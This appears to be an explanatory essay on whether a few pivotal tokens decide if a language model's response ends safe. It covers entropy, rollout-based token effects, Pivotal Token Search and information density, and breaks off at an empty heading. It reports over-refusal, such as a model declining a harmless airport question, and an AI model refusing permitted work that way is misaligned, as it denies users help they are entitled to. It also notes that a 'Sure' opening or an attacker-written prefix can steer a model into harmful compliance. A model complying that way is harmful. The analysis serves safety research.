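# Whether a small number of pivotal tokens decide if a response turns out safe

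## How a model writes a response, and what the claim about pivotal tokens says

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A chatbot's reply may contain hundreds of tokens, and chance plays a part in choosing nearly all of them, so the same model can refuse a dangerous request one time and give usable instructions the next. Some research suggests that a few of those tokens, called pivotal, forking or critical tokens, determine whether the model refuses or complies. If this is right, developers could train, correct and monitor a model at a few points instead of across whole replies, but if it is wrong, safety measures based on it would focus on the wrong parts of the reply.

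### From prompt to response

The prompt is the text that a user sends to the model. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how the model responds as a loop. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can write. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The software then samples a token, which means drawing one at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. The model computes a new distribution for the longer text, and the loop repeats until the response is complete. The prefix is the prompt together with the part of the response written so far.

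Their example starts from the prefix "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If "all" is drawn, it is added to the prefix, and the probability that the next token is "the" becomes 0.77. The ordinary generation loop never removes a token, and every later distribution depends on the tokens already drawn. A single unlucky draw can therefore, in principle, change the rest of the response.

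A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model's raw output is a score z(v) for each token v, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(w)/T)

Here T is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the four probabilities above are for T = 1, they become roughly 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and flatten to 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 at T = 2. A high temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn, including an unlikely first word of a harmful answer. At the other extreme is greedy decoding, which *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) defines as always taking the most probable token. Safety tests often use it because it makes results repeatable, but it yields only one response per prompt, so these tests don't show whether drawing a different token would have changed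 how safe the response was.

Diffusion language models fill in the tokens of a response over a series of passes, called denoising steps, rather than from left to right, so a late position may get its token before an early one. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026), a study of safety in such models, therefore defines "early" in two ways, as the first eight denoising steps and as the first eight positions. Most research on pivotal tokens concerns left-to-right models.

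### Entropy, surprisal and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out the next-token distribution is before the draw:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For the four words after "So long and thanks for", the entropy H is 1.21 nats. It would be 1.39 if the four words were equally likely, which is the maximum for four options, and zero if one word were certain. Raising the temperature T from 0.5 to 2 raises the entropy at this position from 0.94 to 1.34 nats, so figures from two studies are comparable only if both used the same temperature.

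Surprisal concerns the token that the draw actually produced. Tsipidi, Nowak and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story*, give the standard definition, the negative logarithm of the token's probability in its context:

s = −ln p(token written)

The word "all" has a surprisal of 0.82 nats, and "that" has a surprisal of 2.53. The entropy is the average surprisal of all four words, weighted by their probabilities, which is 1.21 nats.

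Entropy and surprisal are easy to confuse because papers use "high-entropy token" as shorthand for a token written at a high-entropy position. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, points out that entropy is a property of the distribution at a position, not of the token chosen there, and that the same word can appear at positions with quite different entropies. Surprisal can be large where entropy is small. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.97 and another 0.03, the entropy is only 0.13 nats, but the second token's surprisal is 3.51 nats when it appears.

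KL divergence compares two distributions over the same vocabulary. In safety research the two usually come from a base model, which developers have trained only to predict text, and an aligned model, which they have made from it by further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Both models receive the same prefix, and the divergence of the aligned distribution p from the base distribution q is

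KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln (p(v)/q(v))

Suppose the prefix is a harmful request and only two first words are possible, "I" (as in "I cannot") and "Sure". The aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the base model gives them 0.20 and 0.80. The KL divergence of the aligned model from the base model is 1.54 nats. Swapping the models gives 3.19, so the order has to be stated. If the models agreed exactly, the divergence would be zero. The aligned model's entropy here is only 0.06 nats, because it is almost certain to write "I". A search for uncertain positions would therefore miss this one, even though training has changed the model's prediction there a great deal.

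### Aligned models and their refusals

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers turn a base model into an assistant. In pre-training, the model learns to continue documents such as books, news articles, code and forum discussions. The resulting base model can already serve as a crude assistant if one formats the request as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and has the model continue the assistant's turn. In post-training, developers adjust the model's parameters to make the assistant's turns more helpful and less harmful. This changes only the probabilities of the next token, and the model still generates its response one token at a time, even when it refuses. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) lists "I cannot", "I apologize" and "I am unable" as typical openings of a refusal.

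Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) sort responses to *XSTest*, their set of test prompts, into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which is any mixture of the two. One model partially refused a question about killing time at an airport. It first declined to promote anything harmful or illegal, then listed pleasant ways to pass the time. Declining a harmless request like this one is called over-refusal. In another case, a model thought a question about where to buy a can of coke was about drugs.

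In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measure two kinds of failure separately. The over-refusal rate is the probability of a refusal given a harmless prompt, and the harmful compliance rate is the probability of unsafe content given a harmful prompt. They sensibly count both refusals and harmless answers as safe outputs, so a token that changes a harmless answer into a refusal has a large effect on refusal but none on safety. Research on single tokens that measures only refusals therefore can't show whether a token affects safety.

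A safe response doesn't have to be a refusal. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for over-refusal, calls refusal "a false binary". OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to training. It trains a model to choose between a direct answer, a refusal that points to alternatives, and a "safe-completion", which gives general guidance but leaves out the operational detail. The opening words of a safe-completion may be fully cooperative, and its safety depends on how specific the later words are.

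### Who decides whether a response is safe

People or models have to label each response. Human annotation is the oldest method. Röttger and colleagues had two people read every response and settled disagreements by discussion. For large numbers of responses, researchers use classifiers, which are existing models trained to flag refusals or harmful text. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, run four classifiers on each final answer and count it as a refusal if at least three agree. Researchers can also give a general-purpose language model written instructions to act as judge, as Qi and colleagues do with GPT-4. Simple keyword matching does poorly because a response can apologise and then comply, or decline without any of the usual phrases.

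Judges can also disagree with one another. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, ask six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it refuses, whether it is safe and whether it carries warnings. A single safe-or-unsafe label reduces all this to one bit, and a token may be pivotal according to one judge's labels but unimportant according to another's.

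Labelling an unfinished response is harder, because "unsafe" can mean either that the text is already harmful or that it is likely to end up harmful. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of safety classifiers, uses both meanings to find the token where a response turns unsafe. Its developers had several models continue the response from a given prefix, and judged the finished responses. They then had a judge assess the prefix alone, since a harmless prefix can have many harmful continuations. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a similar classifier, uses the "onset", the first character of the earliest passage that makes the response unsafe. If a reply to a request for a weapon begins "Sure, here are the steps", the onset comes later, because those five words contain no dangerous information. But they may have made a dangerous ending very likely. Research on pivotal tokens studies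 that likelihood, and the tokens it identifies can come well before any harmful content.

### The claim in four parts

The term "pivotal token" comes from work on mathematics and coding. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a model from Microsoft, uses it for tokens that sharply change the probability that the model will reach a correct answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) proposes the Forking Tokens Hypothesis, which holds that replacing one token with a probable alternative can significantly change the outcome of the text that follows. For safety, the corresponding quantities are the safety probability and the token effect. The safety probability is the chance that a response ends up safe given the prefix so far, and the token effect is the change in that chance when the model writes one more token.

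The hypothesis of Bigelow and colleagues requires only that such tokens exist. The claim that a few of them decide whether a response is safe is more ambitious, and it runs together four statements:

1. Few positions carry most of the influence on the outcome.
2. Those positions lie in predictable places.
3. High entropy identifies them.
4. Acting only at those positions is enough to change the outcome.

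A response can turn out safe without a pivotal token in at least two ways. The first is that many tokens each have a small effect. If the safety probability climbs from 0.50 to 1.00 over a response of 200 tokens, one pivotal token might account for 0.45 of the rise, but each of the 200 might instead add 0.0025. The second is that the prompt may have already fixed the outcome, with a safety probability of 0.99 before the first word and little movement afterwards. Ri and colleagues test for something like this in models that write out their reasoning before answering, by trying to predict the final refusal from the model's internal state before any visible reasoning. Neither case involves large token effects, so telling them apart requires knowing the safety probability at the start.

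Even if a few tokens have most of the influence, their positions may be hard to predict. The opening words are the obvious candidate, particularly under shallow alignment, meaning safety training that changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens. Words that turn an argument, such as "however", are another. But the decisive positions would be unpredictable if they were scattered differently in every response, and could only be found afterwards by compute-intensive resampling. We would expect "Billy woke up in a hotel" and "Billy woke up in a spaceship" to begin different stories, but Bigelow and colleagues also consider a model for which "in a" leads to a summer holiday and "in the" to science fiction.

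Entropy would be a convenient way to find pivotal tokens, since it takes one pass of the model to compute and no resampling. Wang and colleagues even call tokens at high-entropy positions "forking tokens". But a high-entropy position may decide nothing. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model choosing between "company" and "company's", where entropy is high and the meaning hardly changes. A decisive position may also have low entropy. If a model opens with a refusal 97 times in 100 and with "Sure" the other three, the entropy is 0.13 nats, and those three openings could account for nearly all of its harmful answers. Entropy depends on how many tokens are likely and how evenly the probability is spread among them, not on what follows them. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines how many "planning tokens", the points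 of strategic choice in a solution, are high-entropy and, separately, how many high-entropy tokens are planning tokens.

The last statement is about intervention. A developer might train the model only on its pivotal tokens, or replace a token while the model is writing the response. Either method would fall short if the model later returned to its original behavior, as in a reply that opens with "I cannot" and gives the instructions in the next paragraph. It would also fail if the change lasted only when the developer altered tokens at many other positions too.

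But success here would not show that influence was concentrated in the first place. Bigelow and colleagues consider only tokens that the model is likely to write, noting that one could otherwise force in any token, such as "coconut" in place of "hotel". Developers and attackers who can write part of the response are not limited to likely tokens. Suppose a model answers a certain harmful request with "Sure" 999 times in 1,000 and then complies. Almost nothing is decided during its ordinary responses, because the prompt has already made compliance almost certain. But replacing "Sure" with "I cannot" might still produce a refusal.

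## Measuring how much one token changes the outcome

To find out whether a token was pivotal, researchers have to compare the response's chance of ending safely before and after that token. A single response has only one ending, so they estimate each chance by having the model continue the same prefix many times and counting how many of the finished responses are safe. Each continuation is called a rollout.

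### Safety probability and token effect

Let V_t be the safety probability after t tokens:

V_t = P(safe | prefix up to token t)

V_0 is the probability that the response will be safe, given only the prompt. Once the response is complete, V is 1 if a judge labels it safe and 0 if not. The effect of token t is V_t − V_(t−1). All these numbers depend on the model, the temperature and the judge.

Suppose a reply to a harmful request can begin with "I" or "Sure". The model writes "I" with probability 0.9, and 98% of the replies that begin this way turn out safe. It writes "Sure" with probability 0.1, and only 15% of those replies turn out safe. Before the first word, the safety probability is

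V_0 = 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.897

Starting a reply with "I" raises the probability that it is safe from about 0.90 to 0.98, an effect of +0.083. Starting with "Sure" lowers the probability to 0.15, an effect of −0.747. Only one reply in ten begins with "Sure", but those replies make up 83% of the unsafe ones.

Suppose that later in the reply the model chooses between "dangerous", "harmful", "risky" and "hazardous", each with probability 0.25, and the choice doesn't change how the reply ends. The entropy here is 1.39 nats, compared with 0.33 at the first word, but the effect of each of the four words is zero.

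The safety probability before a token is the weighted average of the safety probabilities after each possible token, so the gains and losses at a position cancel out when weighted by probability. For example, if a token with probability 0.9 shifts the safety probability by 0.083, the alternatives must shift it by an average of 0.747 in the other direction, since 0.9 × 0.083 equals 0.1 × 0.747. A token the model writes with probability p therefore can't change the safety probability by more than 1 − p, so a pivotal token must be one that the model might well not have written. If the model is 99% certain to write a word, writing it can change the safety probability by at most 0.01, because the earlier value was already based almost entirely on that word.

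### Concentration as a share of variance

The effects of all the tokens in a response add up to the difference between its final label and V_0. The label is 1 with probability V_0 and 0 otherwise, so the expected square of this difference is V_0(1 − V_0), the variance of the outcome. Squaring the sum of the effects gives the squared effect at each position, plus products of effects at different positions. These products are zero on average, because later effects average zero whatever the model has written before. This leaves

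Σ E[(V_t − V_(t−1))²] = V_0(1 − V_0)

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) proves a similar result for a person who revises a belief as evidence comes in. On average, the squared changes in the belief add up to the uncertainty that the evidence removes.

In the example, the total variance is 0.897 × 0.103 = 0.0924. The first word contributes 0.9 × 0.083² + 0.1 × 0.747² = 0.0620, or about 67%. The four synonyms contribute nothing, and all the other positions account for the remaining third. We can now quantify the claim that a few tokens decide the outcome, for example by saying that five positions account for 90% of the variance.

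The formula also limits how many tokens can have large effects. An effect of 0.2 has a square of 0.04, so the average number of tokens per response with effects of at least 0.2 can't exceed V_0(1 − V_0)/0.04. This limit is 6.25 when V_0 is 0.5 and about 0.25 when V_0 is 0.99, however long the responses are. Any model would therefore have only a few tokens with large effects, so finding this in a particular model is not a discovery. Studies need to measure how much of the variance those tokens account for. If 300 positions shared a variance of 0.25 equally, a typical effect would be about 0.03 and no token would be pivotal.

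Pivotal tokens can still go unnoticed in shares by position if they occur at different positions in different responses. In the earlier example, a response's safety probability climbs from 0.50 to 1.00 in 200 equal steps. Gains and losses cancel on average, so each step must also carry some risk of a fall. If every fall goes straight to zero, half of all responses climb to the end and the other half drop to zero at varying positions. Each position then accounts for only 0.5% of the variance, even though every unsafe response contains one token that took its safety probability to zero. A good test of the claim would therefore also compare the squared effects of tokens within single responses.

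### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow and colleagues tested their Forking Tokens Hypothesis with a method they call Forking Paths Analysis. It has four steps:

1. The model writes one response by greedy decoding, called the base path.
2. At each position, the researchers list up to ten tokens that had a probability of at least 5%. They add each one to the prefix in turn and sample 30 continuations.
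3. A second language model reads each continuation and extracts its final answer.
4. The researchers work out how often each answer occurs after each token, then average over the tokens according to their probabilities. This gives an outcome distribution for every position.

If the only outcomes were "safe" and "unsafe", the distribution at a position would give V_(t−1), the distribution after a particular token would give V_t, and the difference would be the token effect. Bigelow and colleagues depart from these definitions only by weighting each continuation by its own probability. Sampling already produces likely continuations more often, so this weighting counts them twice, and a plain average is enough to estimate V_t.

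To find forks, they measure how far the outcome distribution at each position has moved from the one at the start. They then fit a statistical model that divides this curve into straight segments separated by sudden jumps, called change points. They studied GPT-3.5 on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. Each base path took about a million tokens, and the whole study cost around $500.

| Task | Responses with at least one change point | Mean survival |
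|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names (LastLetter) | 63% | 0.30 |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Factual questions that need several steps (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Multiple-choice maths problems (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| Maths word problems with free answers (GSM8k) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Short stories with one of two set endings (StoryCloze) | 7% | 0.27 |
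| Keeping track of a flipped coin (CoinFlip) | 0% | 0.20 |

At some forks, a single token changed the most likely answer. In one example, the model had to name an actress born on a certain date. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the model wrote "Mia", after which nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. In a maths problem, the most likely answer switched between $3,528 and $504 depending on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by".

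But in six of the seven tasks, most responses had no change point, usually because the model was confident of one answer throughout. In LastLetter, the task with the most change points, many occurred only when the model wrote out the answer itself, so they reveal little about how it got there. The percentages also depend on manual adjustments. The software tended to find change points in nearly flat curves, so Bigelow and colleagues tuned its noise setting and added a little random noise to the data.

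The last column of the table comes from a second analysis, which covers tokens the model could have written but didn't. At each position, it adds up the probabilities of the alternatives that would have changed the outcome distribution by a large amount. With two outcomes, the threshold for a large change is a difference of 0.42 in the probability of either. "Survival" is the chance of completing the response without drawing any such token. Even a 1% risk at each of 200 positions leaves a survival of only 13%.

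Bigelow and colleagues conclude that a response may have a low probability of avoiding a major shift, which is too strong for at least some of their tasks. The coin-flip answers looked settled from the start, yet mean survival was only 0.20. If 99% of the responses to a prompt end with the same answer, at most 2% can ever reach a prefix where the chance of that answer has dropped to a half, because on average at least half of the responses that reach such a prefix end with a different answer. So a survival of 0.20 can't mean that four in five coin-flip responses changed course. The results of the two analyses were also uncorrelated across responses, which makes it hard to treat them as measures of the same thing.

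The 5% cutoff is a problem for studying safety because Forking Paths Analysis would never test a "Sure" that the model writes only 3% of the time, no matter how many of the model's harmful answers began that way.

### Pivotal Token Search

Testing every position is wasteful if most of them have no effect. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* describes a quicker method called Pivotal Token Search. It compares the chance of success before and after a stretch of text, starting with a complete response. If the difference is below a threshold, the search drops that stretch. Otherwise it splits the stretch in two and repeats the comparison on each part, until it reaches single tokens. It keeps the tokens whose effect is above the threshold. For a response of 300 tokens with a single pivotal one, this takes about ten estimates instead of 300.

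"Success" here means a correct answer. A program checks maths answers against a known solution and checks code by running tests on it. The report illustrates the idea with a maths problem that GPT-4o solved, using 529 rollouts after each token and a threshold of 0.2. At the start, the model had a 31% chance of success. Its chances rose sharply when it wrote "negative", which had a probability of only 0.31. The most likely word at that point was "product".

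Microsoft built Pivotal Token Search to produce training data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. These texts are usually whole responses, which contain many improbable tokens that are unrelated to the result and weaken the training signal. Pivotal Token Search instead pairs single tokens that follow the same prefix, one that raises the chance of success and one that lowers it. The rejected token is often not a mistake. In one pair, both tokens began valid ways to solve an equation, but the model was more likely to solve it correctly after the preferred one.

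The developers used only questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, because they found few pivotal tokens in very easy or very hard ones. The variance formula explains why, since the total variance of the token effects is 0.25 at a success rate of 0.5 and 0.16 at 0.2 or 0.8, but less than 0.01 at 0.99.

After training on about 250,000 single-token pairs, Phi-4's score rose from 77.1 to 80.5 on MATH (competition problems) and from 47.3 to 53.6 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Its score for following exact instructions fell from 66.2 to 63.0. When the developers skipped this stage and trained only on whole responses, the model scored 77.6 on MATH and 52.4 on GPQA. The single-token pairs clearly helped, but the report doesn't compare them with pairs made at random positions in the same solutions, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from choosing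 pivotal tokens.

The search can also miss pivotal tokens. Suppose one token lowers the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.3 and another, twenty tokens later, brings it back to 0.8. If both lie in the same stretch, the chance of success is about the same at both ends, so the search doesn't examine the stretch further and misses both tokens. According to the Phi-4 report, the search is guaranteed to find every pivotal token only if the chance of success moves almost entirely in one direction.

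That condition often fails. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the chance of success through solutions to hard competition problems, using 128 rollouts per prefix. They prove that, among solutions that end correctly, this chance rises on average with every token. But it rose without a substantial drop in only 15% to 45% of individual correct solutions, depending on the model. Sampling noise may have caused some of the drops, but it probably doesn't explain the long detours they describe, in which a model follows a promising approach to a dead end and then recovers.

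*Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies tokens at which the chance of a correct answer falls sharply. Measuring that chance only at the ends of fixed four-token stretches revealed 41% of the sharp drops found by testing every token, and using 32-token stretches revealed 35%. Pivotal Token Search chooses its stretches differently, so its miss rate could be higher or lower. It could miss the shift in a response that starts to comply with a harmful request and then turns into a refusal.

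### Noise and cost

The number of safe rollouts varies by chance. With N rollouts, the standard error of an estimate of V is √(V(1 − V)/N), which is 0.0625 for 64 rollouts and a V near 0.5. A token effect is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 0.088. At the usual 5% level, a one-sided test for drops can't distinguish a drop smaller than about 0.15 from chance. Lowering this threshold to 0.05 would take about 540 rollouts per position.

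Testing all 300 positions of a response with 64 rollouts each takes 19,200 rollouts, or about 2.9 million tokens. The number of tokens grows with the square of the response's length, because a longer response has more positions to test and each rollout is longer. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 hours of computing on A100 GPUs to analyse 1,610 responses, or about two and a half hours per response.

Even if no token in the response had any effect, 300 tests at the 5% level would produce about 15 false alarms. To limit these, Ko and colleagues count a drop only if it exceeds 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors. Near V = 0.5, this threshold is about 0.24, and the expected number of false alarms falls below one per response.

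Over 1,610 responses, though, some tokens will still be flagged by chance, and there are signs that many were. Depending on the model, between 9% and 48% of the flagged tokens were ones to which the model had given a probability above 99%. The true effect of such a token can't be more than 0.01, so the drops measured at those tokens must be noise, unless the recorded probabilities differed from the ones the model actually sampled from.

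Fresh rollouts are a good check because a drop due to chance will usually disappear. Ko and colleagues ran this check on wrong answers to school-level maths problems, continuing each one from just before and just after its first flagged token. For Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 60% before the token and 23% after it, so most of those drops were probably real. For Qwen3-4B, the rates were 38% and 36%, but they had only four responses to test.

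Noise distorts the variance share even more, because squaring makes every error positive. With 64 rollouts and V near 0.5, noise adds about 0.008 to the squared effect at each position. Over 300 positions that adds up to 2.3, while the true total can't exceed 0.25. Influence would appear to be spread evenly over the whole response, even if one token had decided the outcome. One remedy is to estimate each effect twice from separate sets of rollouts and multiply the two estimates instead of squaring one, since independent errors cancel on average.

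### Making the estimates cheaper

Neighbouring positions usually have similar safety probabilities, so their rollouts can be pooled. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to run Forking Paths Analysis with less compute. Silico, an AI research agent from Goodfire, did the research and wrote the paper's first draft under human direction.

To see the curves with very little noise, they first sampled 1,000 continuations per candidate token on two multiple-choice questions. Most of the jaggedness disappeared, leaving long stretches that were flat or drifted slowly, separated by a few sudden jumps. The noise shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as it should if it came only from sampling. This is some of the best evidence that influence on an answer is concentrated in a few tokens, though it comes from only two questions.

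The method first looks for change points, then averages nearby positions that have no change point between them. The researchers tested it on 100 multiple-choice questions, against a reference with 200 samples. They resampled one 8-billion-parameter model at every token, and a reasoning model of the same size at every sentence because its responses were much longer. For the model resampled at every token, smoothing made 30 samples about as accurate as 220 unsmoothed ones, and five samples as accurate as 110. Smoothing helped much less at 100 samples.

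Smoothing was slightly less accurate than the raw data for forks of 0.20 or more, the size that the Phi-4 report's example treats as pivotal. Testing fewer positions also increased the error. With 30 samples, the average error near a fork was 0.07 when the researchers tested every fourth token and 0.16 when they tested every sixteenth, at which point they had in effect missed the fork. A sensible compromise would be to use smoothing to find likely forks, then run new rollouts at those positions.

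Researchers may eventually be able to avoid most of the resampling. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, used a model's internal activations to predict how uncertain it was about its final answer at different points in its reasoning. A predictor like this would still need rollouts to train it and check its results.

### From correct answers to safe ones

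None of these methods has yet produced a token-by-token measurement of safety. Forking Paths Analysis measured final answers and story endings, and *Forking Fast* measured multiple-choice answers. Bachmann and colleagues, Ko and colleagues, and Pivotal Token Search all measured correctness. Phi-4's single-token training data included 3,000 pairs in a category that covered both safety and questions the model couldn't answer. But these pairs were only about 1% of the total, and the Phi-4 report doesn't measure their effect on safety separately.

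Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, estimate safety probabilities from rollouts. They took prefixes of 5 to 20 tokens from three models' replies, sampled 16 continuations of each, and had a judge model score the finished responses. The proportion judged unsafe estimates 1 − V_t. Their aim was to train a monitor that predicts this risk, and they don't report the effects of single tokens. Their data wouldn't be well suited to measuring those effects either. With 16 rollouts, a drop in V_t has to reach about 0.29 to be distinguishable from noise, and starting at five tokens misses any change within the opening words, where a refusal usually begins.

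Safety is also harder to measure because judges make mistakes, while a maths answer can be checked against the solution. If a judge mislabels 10% of safe responses and 10% of unsafe ones at random, every measured effect shrinks by a fifth, and the −0.747 for "Sure" becomes −0.60. A judge biased by the opening words would be worse. If it tended to mark anything beginning with "Sure" as unsafe, that token would look more influential than it is.

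The largest obstacle is that an aligned model's safety probability is often very close to 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports an experiment with 313 harmful requests. Sampling 10,000 responses to each request, instead of one, increased the number of requests that got at least one harmful response by a factor of 6 to 60, depending on the model. For many of these requests, the risk was low but not zero. Pivotal Token Search would filter out such prompts because their success rate is far above 80%. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, a set of 64 rollouts will contain no harmful responses 94% of the time. Using 10,000 rollouts at each of 300 positions would solve that problem, but analysing one response would then take three million rollouts.

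## Where information concentrates in text

Measuring surprisal, like measuring entropy, takes one pass of a language model and no rollouts. Linguists have used surprisal since the early 2000s to study how people distribute information in speech and writing, and one influential hypothesis is that people spread it evenly. This hypothesis seems to conflict with the claim that a few tokens decide how a response turns out.

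### Surprisal and reading effort

Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, proposed that a word is hard to process when it rules out much of what the reader still thought possible. Suppose that, partway through a sentence, the structures in which the next word is "fell" have a total probability of 0.1. Reading "fell" eliminates the other 0.9. Hale measures the effort by the word's surprisal, which here is −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats.

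*Expectation-based syntactic comprehension* (Levy, 2007) derives the same quantity by treating effort as the amount of probability a reader must move from some structures to others, measured by the KL divergence of the reader's new beliefs from the old ones. A word with probability p removes every structure that doesn't fit it and multiplies the probability of the rest by 1/p. Each surviving structure then has the same log ratio of new to old probability, ln(1/p), so the divergence equals the surprisal, −ln p. In the example, every surviving structure becomes ten times as likely, so the surprisal is ln 10, or about 2.30. The proof works only if a structure includes the words themselves, so surprisal counts any change in what the reader expects, even a change of wording that doesn't affect the meaning.

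If effort is simply proportional to surprisal, it makes no difference how a speaker distributes a fixed amount of information. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis*, point out that packing it all into one word would cost the listener no more than spreading it over ten. Even spreading becomes the best choice if effort rises faster than surprisal:

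Effort ∝ Σ s(n)^k + cN

Here s(n) is the surprisal of word n, N is the number of words, c is a constant added for each word, and k is greater than 1. With k = 2, two words of 3 nats each contribute 9 + 9 = 18 to the sum, while words of 5 nats and 1 nat contribute 25 + 1 = 26.

### Uniform information density

The uniform information density hypothesis holds that when the grammar allows several wordings, speakers tend to choose the one that spreads information most evenly. A well-known example is the optional "that" in "I think (that) you must go". *Form and function* describes a corpus study by the linguist Florian Jaeger in which speakers were most likely to include "that" after "worry", a verb that rarely introduces a clause, and least likely after "guess", which nearly always does. A clause is unexpected after "worry", and "that" signals it before it begins.

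Two measures of unevenness are standard. The global one is the variance of surprisal around the sentence's mean, μ, and the local one is the average squared difference between neighbouring words:

Global = (1/N) Σ (s(n) − μ)²

Local = (1/(N − 1)) Σ (s(n) − s(n−1))²

Lower values mean more even information. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) gives the surprisal of each word in a photo caption, first from the text alone and then from a model that also has the photo. We can compute both measures from these numbers:

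| | A | polar | bear | is | swimming | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 10.34 | 7.87 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 2.95 | 16.0 | 17.9 |
| Text and photo | 10.45 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 1.43 | 0.39 | 15.8 | 25.6 |

Without the photo, the drop from "polar" to "bear" accounts for 85% of the local measure. The photo makes "polar" easy to predict, which leaves "A" as the only high value. As a result, the global measure barely changes and the local one rises. The value for "A" is suspiciously high for such a common first word in a caption, and it largely determines both results.

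Most of the study's 213,677 captions showed a different pattern. The photo lowered the average global variance of surprisal in 29 of 30 languages, though the change in Hebrew was not statistically significant. In English it fell from 18.25 to 15.57. But photos also make captions easier to predict overall, and variance tends to fall when all the surprisals fall. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean corrects for this, and by that measure the captions became less even in all 30 languages, rising from 0.82 to 1.10 in English. The study treats raw variance as the better guide to processing effort in short captions. Even so, its evidence that photos make captions predictable is stronger than its evidence that they spread information more evenly.

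Evidence from human readers is also mixed. Meister and colleagues tested whether a value of k above 1 better predicted how acceptable people find English sentences and how long they take to read them. It clearly improved predictions of acceptability for all but the simplest language model. For reading times, the best k was often slightly above 1, but never significantly better than k = 1. Acceptability also depended more on how far the surprisal of a sentence's words was from the average for the whole language than on how far it was from the sentence's own average. This suggests that people prefer a rate of information that is normal for the language, and care less about whether it is even within each sentence.

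Clark, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Linguistic Pressure for Uniform Information Density in Word Order*, looked for the same preference in the word order of ten languages. They rearranged the words of real sentences according to invented grammars and compared the results with the originals. In languages that put the verb between subject and object, as English does, the real order spread information more evenly than nearly all the invented ones. The only consistently more even orders were ones no language could use, such as sorting each sentence's words by frequency, which would make "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" identical.

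### Surprisal across a whole document

A broader version of the hypothesis, entropy rate constancy, applies to entire documents. Genzel and Charniak proposed in 2002 that the average entropy per word stays the same from the beginning of a text to the end, provided that the reader takes all the earlier text into account. The language models of the time could use only the last few words, so they tested the idea indirectly, through the relation

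H(word | all context) = H(word | nearby context) − I

where I is the information that the more distant context adds. If the left side is constant and I grows as the text gets longer, entropy given only the nearby context has to rise. They found that it did.

But Verma, Tomlin and Klein (2023) point out in *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* that the rise doesn't prove constancy. Suppose that entropy given nearby words rises from 5 to 6 nats. If distant context reduces entropy by 1 nat at first and 2 nats later, entropy given all the earlier text stays at 4, but if the later reduction is 3 nats, it falls to 3. Verma and colleagues measured surprisal with GPT-2, which can use much more of the earlier text, on two collections of English news and one of Arabic. Average surprisal fell sharply at the beginning of articles in all three. After that it rose and levelled off in one collection,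 kept declining slowly in another, and rose slightly before falling in the third. They caution that human readers remember less of a text than a model does, so surprisal for a person might not decline similarly.

Surprisal within a document also varies with the document's structure. Tsipidi and colleagues tried to predict surprisal in 347 English newspaper articles and 256 Spanish specialist texts, dividing each into discourse units, which are usually clauses. Including a token's position within its unit improved the predictions in both languages, though text structure explained only a small part of the variation. In a follow-up on six languages, *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (2025), Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues found that surprisal rises and falls in regular waves, the strongest of which are one discourse unit long.

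*Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* analyses illustrated stories in 13 languages. Earlier paragraphs and pictures reduced surprisal most at the beginnings of sentences and paragraphs, where new subjects tend to appear. High surprisal at the start of a sentence is therefore normal in ordinary prose and doesn't by itself show that the sentence decides anything important.

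### The branching factor

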